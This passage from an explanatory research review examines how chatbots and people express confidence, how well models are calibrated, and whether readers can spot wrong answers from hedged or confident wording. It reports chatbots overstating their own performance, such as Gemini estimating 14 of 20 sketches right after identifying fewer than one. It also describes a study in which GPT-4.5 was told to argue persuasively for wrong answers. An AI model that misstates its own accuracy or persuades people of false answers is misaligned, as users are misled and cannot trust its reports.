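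The better-informed partner usually prevailed. People with weak evidence picked the right face 7 percent of the time when working alone in the pilot test, and 60 percent of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. On the shapes, which gave the partners less to discuss, pairs chose the better-informed partner's option in about 85 percent of trials and the worse-informed partner's option in fewer than 10 percent.

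In the last experiment, some pairs sat face to face and others typed messages from separate rooms. Pulford and colleagues expected typing to work less well, because it removes facial expressions and tone of voice, but found no significant difference. People can therefore work out who knows more from written messages alone.

It is less clear that they do so from the wording. The researchers did not score how certain each message sounded. Participants rated their own confidence only after the discussion, when a persuasive partner might already have raised it. The typed exchanges were also very short, and partners seldom discussed how sure they were. In one typical conversation, the first partner wrote "A?", the second replied "A", and the first wrote "Yeah".

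A simpler signal of which partner had better evidence was who suggested an answer first. The better-informed partner did so in 73 percent of trials, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.73. People who more often suggested an answer first were also more persuasive, whether their evidence was strong or weak. The signal therefore depended partly on the other partner's willingness to wait. A chatbot that answers nearly every question immediately can't give this signal.

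The method also has known limits. When people had weak evidence, those with more dominant personalities were more persuasive. And the partners had an incentive to be honest, because they earned the most by agreeing on the right answer. Pulford and colleagues contrast this with a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years.

### People and chatbots on the same tasks

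Few studies have put the same questions to people and chatbots. The best-known, *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), compared people's confidence judgments with those of several chatbots. The 2025 journal version covers two years of tests on versions of ChatGPT, Gemini (at first called Bard), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The tasks included predicting American football results and Academy Award winners, answering trivia questions, and identifying hand-drawn sketches.

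Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that both people and chatbots tended to overestimate how well they would do. But in an early round on football games, ChatGPT was well calibrated, Bard was somewhat overconfident, and people were slightly underconfident.

The football study also measured whether people and chatbots were surer of their right predictions. It used gamma, which compares every right prediction with every wrong one and ignores ties:

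$$\gamma = \frac{\text{pairs where the right one has more confidence} - \text{pairs where the wrong one does}}{\text{pairs where the confidence differs}}$$

If *t* is the share of tied pairs, gamma converts to AUROC as follows:

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{\gamma\,(1 - t)}{2}$$

Gamma ranged from 0.05 to 0.24, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.62, or less if there were many ties. People and chatbots did not differ significantly in how well they knew which of their predictions would come true. But football results depend heavily on chance, so this is a poor test of whether someone can recognize gaps in their own knowledge.

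People and chatbots differed most clearly when they estimated their scores afterwards. Cash gives the example of people who expect to get 18 questions right, get 15, and then estimate about 16. The chatbots did not lower their estimates and tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. In the most extreme case, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got more than 14 right. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did.

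This result concerns estimates of a total score, not confidence in individual answers. A person who found most of the sketches hard can lower their estimate without knowing which guesses were wrong, and a chatbot that failed to lower its estimate could still have hedged the answers it got wrong. The result is good evidence that these chatbots did not use their experience of a task to judge how well they had done, but it gives little information about their tone, and the models are now well out of date.

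### The hard-easy effect in models

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested whether 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 share the human tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Each model gave a probability that its answer was correct. Across six question sets, average confidence was 88 percent and accuracy was 79 percent. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59 percent right. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

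The nine-point average depends on the mix of questions, so it is not a general measure of how overconfident models are. One of the six sets tested judgments of how likely a supplied answer was to be right, rather than the models' own answers. The designers had deliberately made about half of the supplied answers false.

To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers wrote a new test called LifeEval. Given a person's sex and minimum age, the model guesses the age at death, then estimates how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from American life tables. For the one-year margin, average confidence was 34 percent and the real chance was 10 percent. For the 20-year margin, confidence was 81 percent and the real chance was 92 percent. In the formula given earlier, these averages give an *r* of about 0.56, so the models'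 confidence rose a little more than half as much as it should have.

Models varied very widely around that average. The last column of the table shows how much overconfidence grew as the questions became harder. Zero means confidence fell as fast as accuracy, and 1 means confidence hardly changed.

| Model | Average confidence | Real chance of being right | Growth of overconfidence with difficulty |
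|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 54% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 54% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 54% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 80% | 53% | 1.00 |

Claude Haiku 3's confidence was about 80 percent whether its answer had to be within one year or 20 years of the correct one. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its confidence almost perfectly. On this measure, where lower is better, the five models sold as reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73. Michael and colleagues write that models consistently struggle to reduce their confidence as tasks become harder, but their results show this mainly for the chat models.

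LifeEval is also easier than judging one's own knowledge. The question states the margin, which indicates how hard the task is and lets a model calculate the odds much as an insurer would. When a model recalls the wrong capital city, nothing in the question indicates how likely the answer is to be wrong. Doing well on LifeEval therefore shows that a model can report a probability it can calculate, but not that it can identify its own factual errors.

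The researchers did not test any people themselves, so they compared the models with findings from earlier psychology research. They can say that models show the same pattern as people, but not whether it is stronger or weaker. They also found that models tend to round their ratings, as people do. Chat models gave a multiple of five in 91 percent of their ratings, compared with 61 percent for reasoning models.

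In 54 cases, a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of answering in the required form. The researchers had no rule for scoring these replies and dropped them, which was reasonable in a study of ratings. But they are the most interesting replies for questions about tone, because they would have shown how the models express doubt in words.

### Which comparisons are fair

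Comparing people and a model on the same questions can be unfair if the questions are harder for one of them. Suppose people get 55 percent of a trivia set right and a model gets 90 percent. Because of the hard-easy effect, the people will probably look more overconfident, even if their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones just as well. Researchers can avoid this by comparing AUROC, or by choosing questions that are about equally hard for both.

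*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that two had a lower (better) Brier score than the human tester. But a model can get a better Brier score by being more accurate, without being any better at spotting its errors. For example, a model that gets 90 percent of answers right and rates every answer at 90 percent scores 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the uniform 60 percent ratings described earlier. There was also only one human tester, who could have been unusually good or bad at the task.

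Comparisons between people and models also have to use the same kind of confidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* concludes that both people and models give confidence ratings that are too high on average but usually higher for right answers. This is a fair summary of ratings, but it does not extend to tone. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) treats "I'm not sure" and "I'm 70% sure" as two forms of the same explicit confidence when a model gives them on request. In conversation, people often say "I'm not sure" without being asked, but models seldom do.

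Kabir and colleagues came closest to comparing people's unprompted wording with a chatbot's when they counted tentative words on Stack Overflow, but they did not separate right answers from wrong ones. None of the studies described here gives an AUROC for the hedges people write without being asked. Those hedges are plausibly a better guide to accuracy than a chatbot's, because people hedge and pause more when they feel less sure of an answer, but nobody has shown this on the same questions.

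Even that comparison would be unfair if it looked only at the answers people gave. On a site such as Stack Overflow, people who don't know the answer mostly don't post one, so the posted answers come from people who think they know. Using only volunteers' answers would therefore make people's plain statements look more reliable than they are when people have to guess. Requiring everyone to answer would remove this filter. Researchers would need to let people stay silent, count how often they did, and give the chatbot the same choice.

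## Whether readers can tell right answers from wrong by the wording

A reader who doesn't know the capital of Vanuatu can't judge from memory whether "Port Vila" is right, but can notice how firmly a chatbot states it. If wording were a good guide to accuracy, such readers would catch many false answers. Two problems could prevent this. Right and wrong answers may sound alike, or they may sound different and readers may miss or misread the difference.

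### Readers' confidence compared with the model's

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared readers' judgments with the models' probabilities. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to 336 trivia questions. For multiple choice, model confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true".

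Each model then explained its answers in response to a prompt that did not mention certainty. In the first experiment, 122 people read 40 explanations each and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the model's probabilities.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
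| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in calibration error the "calibration gap" and the difference in AUROC the "discrimination gap". The calibration gap was about 15 percentage points for the two older models, mostly because readers were too confident, but only two points for GPT-4o mini. The calibration gap also depends on which questions are asked. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 63 percent of these trivia questions right, compared with 85 percent of a larger sample, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident by 22 points.

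The discrimination gap was large for all three models. The readers' AUROC of about 0.6 is close to the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues obtained by coding the tone of newer models' answers. Tone may account for only part of the readers' score, since readers could also judge how hard a question looked or whether an explanation made sense.

The readers had little knowledge of their own to add. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82 percent of their answers matched the model's. When they chose a different option, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. Among the readers of GPT-3.5's explanations, those who rated their knowledge of a topic highly were not clearly better at spotting errors.

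### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers trusted answers more when the stated certainty was higher and when the explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the level of certainty without regard to the model's confidence. Trusting detail could do harm in tasks like the Gemini models' sound identification, where detailed analyses were wrong more often.

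Steyvers and colleagues examined what honest wording would achieve by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they matched "not sure" to confidence up to 65 percent, "somewhat sure" to confidence up to 75 percent, and "sure" to anything higher.

| Model | Readers' calibration error, ordinary wording | Matched wording | Readers' AUROC, ordinary wording | Matched wording | Share of discrimination gap closed |
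|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 65% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 51% |

Readers can evidently use hedges when they appear on the answers more likely to be wrong, so much of the original gap came from the explanations rather than the readers. The size of the improvement is less certain, because nobody in the experiment used a model that hedged reliably, and the researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same ratings they used to measure the improvement. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still above the original 0.59. A further experiment with 81 people and differently worded explanations gave AUROCs of 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2.

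The prompts sometimes changed more than the tone. In one printed example, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not sure the answer was A, then added that the correct answer was D. Even without the hedge, the second statement would make a reader doubt A.

Matched wording did not make the readers' own answers more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. Outside the experiment, they could have looked up the correct one.

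### A trivia game with a scripted assistant

Zhou and colleagues had people play a game about the capitals of little-known countries, in which they could either use an assistant's answer or look it up later. In the first version, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the beginning of a reply from the assistant, called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". They relied on boosted replies 89 percent of the time, plain ones 86 percent and hedged ones 10 percent.

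The low figure for hedges depends on which ones the researchers used. Many of the hedges combined an admission of doubt with "maybe", and people treated milder phrases quite differently.

| Beginning of the reply | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
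| "It's definitely" | 96% |

With 25 people, each person counts for four percentage points, so the exact order of closely ranked phrases means little. But a model that expresses doubt with "I think" would probably still persuade many readers.

In three further versions, each with 25 new people, players saw complete answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had chosen well. Relying on Marvin's answer gained a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong, while looking the answer up scored nothing. In one version, every boosted answer was right and every hedged answer was wrong. Players relied on 94 percent of boosted answers and 7 percent of hedged ones in the early rounds, and on 99 percent and about 1 percent after about 20 rounds. They had little to learn because Marvin used the phrases much as they already expected.

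In another version, Marvin gave five false answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds. Players relied on 73 percent of these false answers and on 81 percent of all boosted answers in those rounds. Since 66 percent of the boosted answers were right, relying on one earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, and anyone who didn't know the capitals should have relied on every boosted answer. Players therefore relied too little under the scoring rules, although Zhou and colleagues describe them as overreliant.

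The lasting effect is better evidence of harm. In later rounds, Marvin's wording was reliable again, yet these players chose correctly only 86 percent of the time. In the third version, where Marvin had hedged five true answers instead, players chose correctly 98 percent of the time in the later, reliable rounds. The confident errors also seem to have made hedges less effective. Players who saw them relied on 9 percent of hedged answers, all of which were wrong, compared with 3 percent in the comparison group.

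These results come from small groups answering one kind of trivia question. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring 20 percent of players to filter out careless ones, which may have removed some who paid attention but misread the hedges.

### Newer phrases and other languages

The closest replication used phrases produced mostly by GPT-4o. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages and tested them in that language and in English. As before, the questions were hard geography trivia, and people saw only the beginning of each reply.

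Readers relied on boosted replies, which contain expressions of certainty, 66 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese. The paper reports that they relied on plain replies even more often. This supports the earlier finding that readers take plain statements as confident, but the rates for boosted replies were lower than the nearly 90 percent found before. Relying on boosted replies was usually sensible, since only 11 percent of GPT-4o's boosted English answers to exam questions were wrong.

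The same people relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Hedges are common in Japanese, and most of the markers GPT-4o used in Japanese were hedges. Readers seem to allow for how often speakers of a language hedge. They might do the same with a model that hedges constantly, and its hedges would then gradually become less useful as warnings.

### Missing signals and missed signals

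A simple formula separates the two problems. Let *h* be the share of wrong or right answers that contain a hedge, and let *r* be how often readers rely on plain or hedged answers. If readers go by hedges alone, then

$$\text{reliance on right answers} - \text{reliance on wrong answers} = (h_{\text{wrong}} - h_{\text{right}})\,(r_{\text{plain}} - r_{\text{hedged}})$$

The first factor describes the text and the second describes the readers. If either is zero, readers rely on right and wrong answers equally.

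The models tested by Sadi and colleagues hedged 24.7 percent of wrong answers and 11.1 percent of right ones, so the first factor is 0.136. The second factor is about 0.77 for the players in Zhou and colleagues' first game. Multiplying the two gives a difference of about 10 percentage points, with readers relying on 78 percent of right answers and 67 percent of wrong ones. Even if readers accepted every plain answer and rejected every hedged one, the difference would be only 14 points. For short answers like these, the wording therefore limits the difference much more than readers' responses to it do. This estimate is rough because it combines different questions and different kinds of hedges. A proper test would measure both factors on the same unprompted answers from a current model.

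When the text gives no useful signal, practice doesn't help unless readers also find out which answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.5 argue for assigned answers to reasoning questions. When people got feedback after each conversation, they followed an always-right assistant 67 percent of the time and an always-wrong one 21 percent. Without feedback, they followed the always-right assistant 38 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 percent. People can therefore talk with a consistently wrong assistant several times without noticing. The experiment doesn't show how GPT-4.5 words its own mistakes, because the researchers told it to be as persuasive as possible whether the assigned answer was right or wrong.

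Other experiments found that people did much worse when a chatbot misled them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered 67 percent of questions correctly when the chatbot was right and 25 percent when it was wrong. They were less confident in their answers when the chatbot was right, possibly because the questions had intuitive but false answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that trust in chatbots made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Even the programmers who tested ChatGPT's answers and had time to run the code missed many of the errors.

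There is clearer evidence that readers miss signals in long replies. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) used model replies to students who had asked for study resources on a false statement. Three hundred people rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading a reply. Some replies contained an outright correction, while others contained only a hint, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 47 percent of the time after an outright correction and 29 percent of the time after a hint. The figures for German speakers were almost the same, but Chinese speakers did not follow this pattern.

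Replies to such requests averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three disputed the statement. Participants were also busy picking out search terms, as a real student might be. The hedges in these replies softened a correction of the user and did not reflect uncertainty about the answer. A reader could therefore mistake politeness for uncertainty, or overlook the correction.

Readers can also notice a signal of confidence and misunderstand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels and percentages. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

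Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions had a confidence label or percentage, and others had source icons, sometimes with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. These cues had only a small effect on how people judged the chatbot, far smaller than the effect of hedges in the trivia game. The game's players could judge only by the opening phrase, while Warren and colleagues' participants had a whole answer to read. Hedges may therefore affect readers less in everyday use than in the game, because readers also judge an answer by its content.
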